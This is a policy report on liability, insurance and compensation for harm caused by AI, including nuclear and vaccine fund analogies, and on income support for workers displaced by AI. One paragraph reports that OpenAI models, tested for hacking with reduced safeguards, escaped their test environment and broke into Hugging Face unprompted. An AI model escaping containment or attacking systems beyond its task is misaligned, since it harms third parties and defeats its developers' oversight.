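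Each member state must pass a law to put the Directive into effect, and the deadline is also 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late October that Germany had made significant progress but that Spain was still at an early stage. On 4 December, *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Matheson, reported that Ireland had promised to meet the deadline but had not published a draft. A directive does not in itself oblige a private company to pay anyone, so if Spain is late, the man in Madrid may have to rely on older Spanish law or sue the Spanish state for the delay.

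Britain is considering a similar change. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed treating software and AI as products, but its final report is not due until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

### Why the EU dropped its AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on someone's fault. It would have helped victims get evidence and prove causation in cases that product liability doesn't cover, such as a biased loan refusal. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

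In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted them to also cover testing and development, which would close the gap in liability for agents that cause damage before release. Arba Kokalari, the centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the July amendments to the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But the Act does not entitle victims to damages, however strictly the AI Office enforces it.

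Italy has acted on its own. Under a decree in force since 30 September 2026, anyone harmed by an AI system can ask a court to order disclosure, rely on a rebuttable presumption of causation, and claim directly from the liable party's insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. Claiming directly from the insurer helps if the company has gone bankrupt, because the insurer still has to pay.

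### Suing AI companies in the United States

American victims mostly sue under state law. Dozens of private suits, including the Raine case, allege that ChatGPT contributed to suicides, mental health crises or violence. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the states' complaints, which were filed separately but coordinated through the same lawyers.

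The states allege that OpenAI misled users about ChatGPT's safety and made the chatbot so agreeable that it reinforces delusions and encourages self-harm. They also call it a public nuisance, an old legal claim used against dangers to a whole community. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they want court orders to change how the chatbot treats young users, along with civil penalties, damages, and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. The courts have not yet ruled on these claims. An attorney general may be able to force changes that no single family could, but any penalties would go to the states, so bereaved parents would still need to sue separately.

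The law is less settled when an agent causes damage by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had told them to attack it. Courts have heard few such cases, and liability under some of the relevant laws depends on what a person knew or intended, as The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* points out.

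*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes applying strict liability to advanced AI. Under this rule, which American courts already apply to activities such as blasting, whoever creates the danger pays for the harm, however careful they were. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) warns that the rule might not work, could restrict open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. For example, a developer that has to pay for harm an accountancy firm causes with its model may decide to offer accounting services itself.

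A narrower proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would extend the main federal law against hacking. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it in October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Companies that run agents would be liable if they knowingly used one that recklessly caused damage. The bill would help a company like Hugging Face, but not the family of a teenager. The same month, a House Democrat circulated a broader draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026).

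A victim who wins a lawsuit may still get little if the company has no money. Character.ai, a chatbot company that families had sued over harm to teenagers, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Kahn's newsletter. People with unpaid claims against a bankrupt company usually share what is left with its other creditors.

### What insurers now exclude

Liability insurance would protect victims if the company responsible went bankrupt, but insurers are starting to withdraw cover for harm involving AI. ISO, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has produced three clauses on generative AI that an insurer can add to a general business policy. One of them, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, arising from generative AI (Carrier Management, 2026). Some insurers have gone further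 with "absolute" exclusions, which remove all cover if the use or development of AI is involved (Lathrop GPM, *The AI Coverage Gap*).

A clinic could therefore lose its cover for an injured patient because a member of staff consulted a chatbot. It is unclear how often this will happen. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that insurers were rushing to file the clauses with state regulators, but that nobody would know how widely insurers were using them until customers renewed their policies.

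Insurers have good reason to be nervous about covering injuries caused by AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists conditions that a risk should meet before an insurer can cover it. Losses should occur at random, the largest possible loss should be limited, and both sides should be able to accept the premium. House fires mostly meet these conditions because one fire rarely affects houses in another town. But a flaw in a popular AI model could injure thousands of its users on the same day.

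Trout, who estimated that commercial cover would probably be limited to about $20 billion per company, proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophes. A single specialised insurer would provide it, either a mutual company owned by the developers or an association of insurers that share the risk. An ordinary insurer with a few small AI policies may find it cheaper to wait for claims than to study the models, but Trout thinks a specialised insurer with billions at stake would invest in predicting disasters and press developers to prevent them. The premiums would be high, but Trout expects the major developers to be able to afford them. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout compared this role to a regulator's but did not think it could fully replace one.

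### The American nuclear scheme

Trout's model is nuclear power. In the 1950s, investors were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could ruin them. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which limits how much a reactor's owner can owe the public and sets up layers of money to pay the claims. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the current amounts:

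1. The owner buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025.
2. If claims exceed $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay up to about $158 million for each one, wherever the accident happened. This would raise about $15 billion.
3. If a court finds that this may not be enough, owners can owe another 5 per cent, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
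4. After that, Congress has to decide whether to provide more.

Owners pay almost nothing into the industry layer until an accident happens. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls the payments they make afterwards "retrospective premiums".

The biggest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses within days and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. In all, they paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million then available. But the last lawsuit was not resolved until 2003.

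The scheme has therefore never had a disaster that required money from the other owners. Compensation for the Fukushima accident of 2011 has exceeded ¥10 trillion, several times what the American scheme could raise. The limit on liability also works as a hidden subsidy. Suppose a reactor has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. With total liability limited to $16 billion, the industry avoids an expected cost of $8.4 million a year for that reactor (0.01 per cent of $84 billion), more than seven times the average premium. The public bears that cost in higher taxes or unpaid claims.

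*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for AI catastrophes, in which the government would cover losses above what insurers and the industry can pay. It cites the nuclear scheme, Price-Anderson, as a precedent for this government cover, but that act only commits Congress to consider providing more money when losses exceed the liability limit. An AI statute with the same wording would not guarantee victims anything above that limit. An EU country could not adopt such a limit for injuries covered by the revised Product Liability Directive, which forbids national caps on what a liable company owes an injured person.

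### The American vaccine fund

Most AI injuries will be much smaller than a meltdown, and there may be thousands of them. Congress faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when parents sued over injuries they blamed on childhood vaccines. Some manufacturers left the market and others raised their prices (KFF, *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs*, 2026). In 1986, Congress set up the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which pays people whether or not anyone was careless. An excise tax on each dose funds the program.

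A person who believes a vaccine injured them files a petition with a federal court, where one of eight officials called special masters decides it. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon the symptoms must appear. If an injury matches the table, the special master normally presumes the vaccine caused it. Otherwise, the person has to prove the cause with medical evidence. People dissatisfied with the result may then be able to sue in an ordinary court, with some restrictions.

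By 1 August 2026, the programme had compensated 13,310 petitions and dismissed 13,360, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from the Health Resources and Services Administration, which helps run it. The programme had spent $5.67 billion, including about $650 million on lawyers, whom it often pays even when the petition fails. The average award was about $380,000.

A decision takes two to three years on average, partly because Congress fixed the number of special masters at eight while the number of petitions grew. The trust fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025, so money is not the obstacle. The programme still applies the $250,000 cap that Congress set in the 1980s, although inflation has more than halved its value. Changing the table is politically contentious. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wants it to include conditions such as autism, although the programme examined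 in detail whether vaccines cause autism and found no evidence that they do.

A second American programme covers vaccines and drugs used in public health emergencies, including Covid-19 vaccines. It has no judges, does not pay for lawyers, and has no injury table for most of these products. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that by 1 June 2026 the programme had found 149 of 8,004 decided claims eligible, fewer than 2 per cent. Some of the rejected claims were probably weak. A legislator who promises a "no-fault fund" for AI could create either kind of programme, depending on what the law requires people to prove.

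An AI fund could use a table to presume the cause of some injuries. For example, it might presume that a chatbot caused an overdose if the patient's chat history shows that the chatbot gave the wrong dose and a hospital admitted the patient within two days. Suicide is much harder to put in a table because it has many causes and no typical delay after a chatbot conversation. A generous rule would pay for many deaths that the chatbot did not cause, and a strict one would reject most families.

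The vaccine tax also does not depend on a manufacturer's safety record, so it does little to encourage care. Vaccines, unlike chatbots, at least need a licence before sale. An AI fund that replaced lawsuits would therefore remove one of the main reasons for a developer to be careful. A better fund would pay victims quickly and then sue the developer to recover the money. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive already lets member states set up funds for victims when the liable company is insolvent, preferably without using public money.

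### The state as last payer

If a disaster costs more than the industry can pay, the government will face strong pressure to help the victims, whether or not it has promised to. Trout gives this as one reason for governments to charge developers a premium. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), another of Trout's papers, proposes a way to divide the revenue from these premiums among research projects.

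The method, called quadratic financing, rewards projects that many developers support. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, because the square roots, in millions, add up to four, and four squared is 16. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets only $4 million. Research that helps the whole industry would get more of the money than one developer's favourite project.

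Weil would use the courts instead. When a small accident resembles a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, the jury would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose a type of failure causes 100 accidents costing $5 million each for every $100 billion disaster. Adding $1 billion to the damages in each small case would make the developer pay for the disaster in advance, while it still has money. If the ratio is really 1,000 to one, the right amount to add is $100 million, and a jury has little evidence for choosing between the two ratios. Trout also objects that some of the worst risks may not produce any small accidents that resemble them.

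A government that charges developers a premium faces the same uncertainty, and developers will argue for the lower estimate of the risk. If the state promises to pay up to $9.5 billion, a fair annual premium is $9.5 million when the yearly chance of having to pay the full amount is one in 1,000, and $95 million when it is one in 100.

Moral hazard is a further problem, because a developer has less reason to prevent losses that others will pay for. Trout thinks this effect is small if developers and their insurers must cover a high enough amount themselves, since beyond some level they can do little more to prevent a disaster. That may be true of a developer that stands to lose $5 billion, but probably not of one that stands to lose only $500 million.

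The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has rejected protecting AI companies from liability. He called it "good business for them, bad business for the American people", according to The Blaze's *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech* (2026). His objection applies to any scheme that limits what a developer owes, but it is weaker against one that makes the developer pay first and uses public money only for the remaining compensation.

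### Paying for a $20 billion disaster

Suppose a developer's AI agents disable hospitals and water systems in several countries and do $20 billion of damage. Under a scheme like the one for nuclear accidents, the developer's insurer would pay the first $0.5 billion. Five frontier developers, including the one at fault, would then pay $2 billion each, and the state would pay the remaining $9.5 billion.

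Suppose that two of the five developers are insolvent, so the pool raises only $6 billion and is $4 billion short. The law could make the state, the three solvent developers or the victims bear this loss.

| Billions of dollars | All five pay | State fills the gap | Survivors fill the gap | Nobody fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Developers | 10 (2 each) | 6 (2 each) | 10 (3.33 each) | 6 (2 each) |
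| State | 9.5 | 13.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Unpaid claims | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If the state fills the gap, its bill rises by 42 per cent. If the surviving firms fill it, each pays two-thirds more than it expected, which could bankrupt another of them. If nobody fills it, victims get 80 cents for each dollar of their claims. An extra charge of 5 per cent, as in the nuclear scheme, would raise only $0.3 billion from the three surviving firms.

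The nuclear pool is much safer than a pool of five AI developers because it covers 95 reactors, so losing one reduces the total by about 1 per cent rather than 20 per cent. AI developers are also more likely to fail at the same time, because a disaster on this scale might frighten customers and investors away from all of them. A law that relies on an industry pool should therefore require each developer to set aside its $2 billion contribution in advance or obtain a bank guarantee for it.

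The scheme would also be too generous to a rich developer. The developer at fault pays $2 billion of a $20 billion loss and its insurer pays another $0.5 billion, even if the developer is a company like Alphabet or Microsoft that could pay the whole amount. The law should make such a company pay as much as it can before drawing on the pool or the state's money. If victims cannot wait for the courts to settle this, the state could pay them first and recover the money from the developer later.

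### Dividing the work between the regulator and the courts

The AI regulator should set the safety standards, because its decisions can save each victim from having to prove the same technical facts. If the AI Office found that a developer had broken a mandatory safety rule, thousands of victims could use the finding to have a court presume that the product was defective under the revised Product Liability Directive. The court would also take any official recall into account. A breach of the voluntary Code of Practice would not by itself create that presumption.

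The regulator should also collect evidence about incidents. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to a Reuters report that Porcaro cites. A smaller company than Hugging Face might never have discovered who attacked it. The regulator could require developers to keep records of what their agents do and to give those records to courts, insurers and any compensation fund. Insurers would then also have some data for setting premiums.

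Before a developer releases a model, the regulator should check that the developer has the insurance and guarantees the law requires. This would be a simple check of documents, similar to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's requirement that reactor owners prove they can pay claims. But the EU's AI Act does not require developers to carry insurance, so the AI Office would need a new law before it could refuse a release for this reason.

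Courts or a compensation fund should decide who was injured, what caused the injury and how much to pay. A body with the AI Office's 71 enforcement staff could not examine thousands of medical files. When there isn't enough money for everyone, someone also has to decide who gets paid first. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents in the US, a federal court must approve a plan for distributing the money before payments exceed 15 per cent of the available funds. Some financial regulators can order companies to pay their customers, but an AI regulator that had cleared a model for release would have to admit its own mistake to rule in a victim's favour.

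## Supporting workers who lose jobs or pay to AI

A person injured by an AI system may be able to sue someone, but the Lyon clerk depends on the benefits system. To improve that system for people like her, legislators need to find out how many workers AI is displacing and decide whether to help only those workers and how much of their loss to cover.

### How many jobs has AI taken?

The most quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps dismissed employees find new work. It counts the job cuts that employers announce and records the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) put the total for November 2026 at 75,321, 71 per cent more than in October. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of these cuts, or 28 per cent, according to *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German summary of the figures. Between January and November, they blamed it for 142,393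 of the 692,510 cuts they announced.

Some employers never carry out the cuts they announce. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) also notes that a company that hired too many people in a good year may prefer to tell investors that it is automating, a practice that critics call "AI washing". Announced cuts blamed on AI averaged only about 13,000 a month, while American employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Total announced cuts were 41 per cent lower than in the same months of 2025, and unemployment was 4.1 per cent in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). But the count of AI-related cuts can also be too low, because a company that stops hiring has nothing to announce.

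Economists have tried to avoid relying on the reasons employers give for job cuts. They rank occupations by how much of the work AI can do, then check whether employment has fallen more in the highest-ranked ones. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford did this with records from ADP, a large payroll company. After allowing for changes that affected a whole firm, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 per cent in the most exposed occupations compared with the least exposed. Employment among older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. The same year, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard used résumés and job advertisements from 285,000 American firms. Firms that had begun to recruit people to build generative AI into their work later employed fewer junior staff than other firms, mostly because they hired fewer of them.

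In The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, an economist who has studied the question with a Brookings researcher doubts that AI caused these declines. They began right after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, when few companies knew how to use it. Interest rates had also risen sharply that year, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The economist's research found no mass disruption. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, matched the answers to official records of pay and hours, and ruled out an average effect on either of more than about 1 per cent.

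The Danish and American results may both be right. People in their early twenties make up a small part of any occupation, so a sharp fall in their employment would barely change the average. Records of people with jobs also contain little information about those whom nobody hired. If AI affects hiring first, the first people harmed will be young people who have never paid into an unemployment scheme.

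All of these studies used data from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved greatly since then. In October 2026, CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* still reported that economists saw no major displacement and that most AI layoffs were in the technology industry. Forecasts vary widely. RAND's *Tax Policy Options to Promote Employment and Mitigate Federal Revenue Impacts* (2026) cites estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15 per cent of working hours over 10 to 15 years. If those hours disappeared as whole jobs, the United States, with about 160 million workers, would lose between 1.1 and 2.4 million jobs a year. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, said in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. A support scheme therefore has to be affordable if AI displaces few workers and able to grow quickly if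 it displaces many.

### Should workers have to prove that AI took their job?

Suppose that AI displaces a million workers in a year and that another three million lose their jobs for other reasons. Paying $15,000 to each worker displaced by AI would cost $15 billion, and paying all four million would cost $60 billion. Limiting payments to the first group could save $45 billion, but only if officials can tell the two groups apart.

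The United States spent 60 years trying to support workers who lost their jobs to imports. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), by the American think tank Equitable Growth, covers the history of the programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). President Kennedy proposed it to win support for lower tariffs, and Congress passed it in 1962. Workers could get up to 75 per cent of their old wage for a year, but only if they showed that a trade agreement had increased imports and that these imports were the major cause of their job loss. In more than six years officials received 26 applications and approved none.

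Congress relaxed the test in 1974 and gave officials 60 days to decide. Between 1975 and 1981 they approved 1.3 million workers. The Reagan administration then judged claims more strictly, and the approval rate fell from 81 per cent in 1980 to less than 15 per cent in the next two years. Many workers stopped applying, perhaps because they thought the programme no longer existed.

Even in its better years, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) reached only a minority of the workers who lost jobs to imports. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated that Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Some applicants waited months or years for a decision. Equitable Growth concludes that officials put more effort into excluding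 ineligible workers than into enrolling eligible ones. TAA lapsed in 2022 when Congress did not renew it. It now serves only workers approved before then, and the Trump administration has proposed ending it.

Proving that AI caused a job loss would be harder than proving that imports did. Officials judging a Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) claim could look up how many foreign shirts or car parts had entered the country, but there is no equivalent record of the work AI does, such as the number of insurance claims a model has processed. They would have to rely mainly on what the employer told them. Workers would therefore qualify if their employer announced that it was automating to impress investors, but get nothing if it blamed the economy to avoid bad publicity.

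The European Union created a similar programme, the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, in 2006, and has since largely stopped requiring proof of what caused the job losses. Under the regulation that took effect in 2021, a national government can apply after almost any large restructuring, including one due to automation. Eligibility now depends mainly on how many jobs are lost. A single employer, together with its suppliers, normally has to make at least 200 people redundant within four months, down from 1,000 when the fund began. The clerk would therefore qualify only if many colleagues lost their jobs with her, and the French government would have to apply on their behalf.

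The fund pays 60 to 85 per cent of the cost of training, career advice and job-search allowances, but it does not replace unemployment benefits. By the mid-2020s it had offered roughly €700 million to help about 170,000 workers, or about €4,000 each. The Commission has reported that around 60 per cent of participants found work, but without a comparison group nobody knows how many would have done so anyway. In 2013 the EU's auditors found that approval took 41 weeks on average and that a third of the money went on income support that national governments would have paid in any case. The current regulation lasts until the end of 2027. In 2024 EU governments cut the fund's yearly limit from €186 million to €30 million, in 2018 prices, which would help 7,500 workers a year at €4,000 each.

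Fairness is another reason not to base support on the cause of a job loss. Otherwise, a programmer who earned $180,000 before AI replaced her could receive far more help than a cleaner whose employer went bankrupt. Equitable Growth therefore recommends raising the minimum support for everyone who loses a job, and adding special help only for workers whose skills have lost their value.

The best argument for a special scheme is political. Yotam Margalit, a political scientist, found that in the 2004 election American voters punished the governing party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was stronger where officials had rejected more TAA applications. Voters may well react similarly to AI layoffs, which gives a government a reason to show it is helping. But his finding on rejected applications suggests that promising help and then turning most people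 away could cause more anger.

### What happened to workers who lost out to Chinese imports

Autor, Dorn and Hanson measured how much of the income lost to Chinese competition was replaced by public programmes. They divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and compared those that made goods China was starting to export, such as furniture and toys, with those that did not. To exclude changes that began in America, they looked at which Chinese exports to other rich countries were also growing.

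For every $1,000 of extra Chinese imports per worker over a decade, yearly wage income fell by about $550 per adult. Government payments rose by only about $58 per person, roughly a tenth of the loss. Medical benefits accounted for about $18 of this, retirement pensions for $10 and disability benefits for $8. Unemployment insurance added about $3, and Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress designed for these workers, added 23 cents.

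Disability insurance therefore provided more than 30 times as much as TAA. That is an expensive way to support displaced workers, because people who receive American disability benefits seldom return to work. Wages in these places were still depressed more than ten years later, which Stout (2025), in *AI's Labor Impact Will Emerge from the Institutions that Govern Its Use*, blames on weak retraining and safety nets and on Americans' growing reluctance to move. AI might spread its damage more evenly, since it can do office work anywhere, but a city that relies on call centres could suffer as furniture-making towns did.

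Studies have reached different conclusions about whether TAA helped the workers who did get into it. The US Labor Department paid Mathematica, a research company, to compare participants with similar unemployed workers. After four years, participants had nearly caught up in employment and pay but had not made up for the income they lost while training. Mathematica's 2012 report estimated the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant.

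The economist Benjamin Hyman found a better comparison by using the way the Labor Department assigned cases. Some investigators approved far more petitions from the same industry than others did, so similar groups of workers could get different answers by luck. Hyman followed them through 20 years of census data. Workers who took part gave up about $10,000 of income while they trained, but earned about $50,000 more over ten years. The gain faded with time, though only in states where training was short. Mathematica followed workers for only four years, which included a deep recession, so Hyman's result is probably the better guide to what good training can do. But most displaced workers never entered the programme, and his result does not prove that training would work as well for millions of people at once.

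The evidence for wage insurance is stronger. It pays workers who take a new job at lower pay part of the difference for a limited time. Under TAA, workers over 50 could get half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after the age limit. Those who qualified were 8 to 17 per cent more likely to be working during the first two years, and they earned about $18,000 more over four years, a rise of 26 per cent. The government recovered the cost through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment payments.

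A larger scheme might not pay for itself. TAA participants could otherwise draw support for up to two and a half years, so the government saved a lot whenever one of them went back to work early. If jobs became scarce everywhere, an insured worker who quickly accepted a job might only be taking it from someone else.

### Costing the support for one worker and for a million

Suppose an American who earned $60,000 a year spends 26 weeks unemployed and then finds a job that pays $45,000. Unemployment insurance replaces 40 per cent of her old pay while she is unemployed, and wage insurance then covers half the difference between her old and new pay for two years.

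| | Pay lost | Support received |
|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks without work | $30,000 | $12,000 |
| Two years at $45,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | $27,000 |

She gets back 45 per cent of her loss. Supporting a million workers like her would cost $27 billion, and supporting the 1.1 to 2.4 million a year implied by the forecasts that RAND cites would cost roughly $29 billion to $65 billion a year. Most of these workers should already qualify for unemployment insurance, so only part of this would be new spending. For a million workers, the new part is the $15 billion for wage insurance.

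Her benefits depend heavily on where she lives. Florida has long limited benefits to $275 a week and, when unemployment is low, to 12 weeks, so she would receive $3,300 there instead of $12,000. The clerk in Lyon is better protected, because French unemployment insurance would pay her about 57 per cent of her €30,000 salary, normally for up to 18 months if she is under 55.

The two-year limit also leaves out much of the loss. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in the 1980s, and found they were still earning about 25 per cent less five or six years later. The worker in the example has also lost 25 per cent of her pay. If her pay never recovers, she loses $172,500 over ten years, more than six times the $27,000. Legislators who promise to make displaced workers "whole" would have to pay much more than any current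 proposal offers.

Wage insurance this generous would probably not pay for itself. For each week sooner the worker returns to a job, the government saves about $460 in unemployment benefits and collects perhaps $215 in taxes, so she would have to return about 22 weeks sooner to cover the $15,000. Legislators should therefore budget for most of the cost and not count on the savings.

### The proposals of 2026

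| Proposal | Who is covered | What they get | Where the money comes from | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | More of the unemployed, including gig workers; extra help for people displaced by technology | Minimum benefit standards; up to 52 weeks when unemployment is high; up to 26 extra weeks while retraining | A companion bill would tax data centres | States, under federal minimum standards |
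| Solidarity Insurance | Workers who choose a union-run fund | Unemployment benefits, job search help and retraining | Contributions from employers and workers, plus federal subsidies | Unions and worker centres, alongside state funds |
| Equitable Growth | Everyone who loses a job, with extra help for the hardest hit | Quick income support and training | Possibly taxes on those who profit most from AI | Government, building on unemployment insurance |
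| Third Way | More of the unemployed; wage insurance for mid- and late-career workers | A basic national benefit that grows when layoffs rise | Employer taxes, under new rules | Federal government |
| Marinescu | People displaced by AI, plus a small payment to everyone | Longer benefits, retraining, wage insurance and a cash dividend | A tax on the digital sector pays for the dividend | Government |

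Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act in October 2026. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits would last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 per cent, compared with the present 26. Unemployment would have to more than double from 4.1 per cent to reach that threshold, which would mean about 7.5 million more people out of work. In the recession that began in December 2007, national unemployment did not pass 8.5 per cent until March 2009. AI could eliminate most of the jobs in a few occupations without raising national unemployment to that level.

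The bill's "transition wages" would help in that case because they depend on losing a job to technology, not on the national rate. The extra 26 weeks would cost another $12,000 for the worker in the example, or $12 billion for a million such workers. But transition wages would bring back TAA's problem, because state officials would have to decide who had lost a job to technology. The bill's "jobseeker's allowance", for people outside ordinary unemployment insurance, has no such test. If it also covered young people looking for a first job, it would reach the group that the Stanford and Harvard studies found most affected. Democrats do not control the Senate, so the bill is unlikely to pass soon.

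Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes that workers could move, along with their contributions, from the state fund to one run by a union or another certified workers' organisation. Unions already run unemployment funds in Belgium, Denmark, Finland and Sweden, which have some of the highest rates of union membership in the world. These funds can lose members quickly if they become too expensive. In Sweden, hundreds of thousands of people left after the government raised the fees in 2007. Hertel-Fernandez's version is safer because the state funds would continue. It would not raise benefits by itself, so it comes with other reforms to close the gaps in unemployment insurance. Finding members might also be difficult. Brookings reports that fewer than 6 per cent of private-sector workers belong to a union, and that the occupations most exposed to AI are among the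 least unionised.

The think tank Equitable Growth bases its proposals on its history of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). It wants a legal deadline for approving help, and automatic eligibility for workers in certain high-risk occupations so that officials do not have to investigate each claim. It also wants support to begin before a layoff, for example by giving employers incentives to warn workers earlier than the 60 days that US law now requires for mass layoffs. Its *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers now.

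The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centrist think tank, would set a national minimum for unemployment benefits and expand support automatically when layoffs rise. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) proposes insurance to support people through a temporary disruption. If work became permanently scarce, the government could increase the dividend until it provided a substantial income.

For more than 20 years, Robert Litan of Brookings has proposed insurance against lower pay. *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (Brainard, Warren and Litan, 2005) recommended paying long-serving workers half of their lost earnings for two years, up to $10,000 a year. It put the cost at about $25 a year for each worker in the country, or some $3.5 billion in all. The worker in the example would receive her full $15,000 under this plan, compared with $10,000 under TAA. *A detailed,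 affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, October 2026) gives costs for a scheme to protect workers from disruption by AI.

### Would better unemployment insurance be enough?

The Argument's article opposes any special scheme for AI, which it calls "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders". Every state already has unemployment insurance, which pays laid-off workers whatever the cause of the layoff. Predictions about particular occupations have often been wrong. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said a decade ago that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. A government that had acted on his prediction would have spent money on the wrong people. The Economic Policy Institute (2026), a think tank close to the unions, also prefers general measures such as better social insurance, easier union organising and low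 unemployment.

Both arguments are strong on cause, but American unemployment insurance is in poor condition. Only about one in four unemployed workers receives benefits, and in some states fewer than 13 per cent do, according to Common Dreams' *AI Is Changing Work*. With coverage that low, the system will not stabilise the economy very well. NELP's *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), from a group that campaigns for workers' rights, describes how state computer systems, neglected for decades, struggled when millions applied at the start of the pandemic. States concentrated on paying people quickly and paid less attention to fraud. The Argument agrees that the system needs repair, so its proposal also involves substantial new legislation, even if it sounds like leaving things alone.

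Repairing unemployment insurance would still leave a gap. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that the programme gives temporary and partial support. If a 50-year-old whose occupation has disappeared goes back to work after six months, her payments stop, although half of her loss over the next two years is still to come. Wage insurance fills this gap, and it can do so without requiring proof of what caused the job loss.

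Other writers think it is too early for the government to do much. Leicht and Ball, in *Betting on Humans*, argue that nobody can know which industries, age groups or kinds of job AI will affect, and that the first signs of permanent job loss would look much like ordinary industrial change. They warn most strongly against bans on automation, compulsory reviews before layoffs and job guarantees, since evidence from Europe links strict job protection to less innovation. Solon and Gramm (2026), in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, go further and argue that earlier safety nets failed and that new ones could leave millions idle. Marinescu answers that research has generally found generous benefits discourage work only a little, and that this effect matters less if jobs are scarce.

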